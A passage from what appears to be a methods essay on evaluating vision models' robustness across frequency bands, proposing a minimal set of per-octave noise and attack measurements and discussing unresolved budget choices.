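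Muthukumar and colleagues' 30 types of corruption offer wider coverage, including blue noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, and brown and plasma noise, which are strongest at low ones. Researchers may also choose a band to suit the task. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) alters high frequencies to test whether models can tell real photographs from generated ones, and middle frequencies to test their captions. Results from two such different tasks do not show in which band the models are less robust.

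Public rankings are of little use for comparing robustness across bands. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under norm-bounded attacks, which may use any frequency, so its score does not show which band an attack exploited. ImageNet-C results are more informative if researchers report each corruption separately, but most corruptions cover several bands.

For vision-language models, the wording of the question also affects the results. Bucarelli and colleagues added polite filler to questions without changing their meaning. For the larger Qwen3-VL model, this cut the variance of the change in confidence by 70% on one set of questions and 81% on the other. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* averaged its curves over 25 wordings because the answers depended on the phrasing. A comparison between bands should therefore use the same set of wordings for each band.

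### A minimal set of measurements

A claim that a defence makes a network robust across the spectrum needs at least the following:

1. Clean accuracy for the defended network and for an undefended one with the same architecture and training data, with several training runs of each.
2. A curve for each octave that shows accuracy against the $\ell_2$ length of the change, both for random noise and for an attack optimised within the octave. The attacks should use the same number of steps in every octave, and the curves should continue until the attack succeeds on nearly every image.
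3. The limits of each band in cycles per image, the resolution at which the network receives the image, and the average energy of the test photographs in each band.
4. The share of images that withstand the attacks in every octave, and the share that withstand an attack free to mix octaves.
5. Accuracy on natural corruptions, listed by type and severity, including several smooth ones that were not used in training.

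Measuring the noise and attack curves at seven octaves and five lengths takes 70 test conditions, about as many as the 75 in ImageNet-C, although the attacks take much more computation. If the claim is also about which frequencies the network uses, researchers need to test it with each band removed or scrambled.

With these curves, the comparison depends less on the choice of budget. If the defended network's curve is below the undefended network's at every perturbation length in some octave, the defence has caused an absolute loss in that octave under any budget. If its curve is higher at every length in every octave, the defence is an improvement under any budget. Where the curves cross, the result depends on the budget, and readers can use the photographs' energy in each band to convert from equal norms to equal shares of that energy.

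Researchers have no agreed rule for setting budgets across bands. Equal norms are easy to reproduce but don't account for the viewer or the photograph. Equal visibility suits attacks meant to go unnoticed, but is of little relevance to fog, which is dangerous even though it is visible. For fog and sensor grain, the best budget may be the range of strengths that the cameras record, which will differ from town to town.

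There is no standard way to weight frequency bands when combining them into one score, and no agreed limit on how much a defence may reduce clean accuracy. It is also unsettled whether a test should let an attacker change several bands at once. Attacks on one band at a time are easier to interpret, but the same picture can contain both fog, which is low-frequency, and grain, which is high-frequency.
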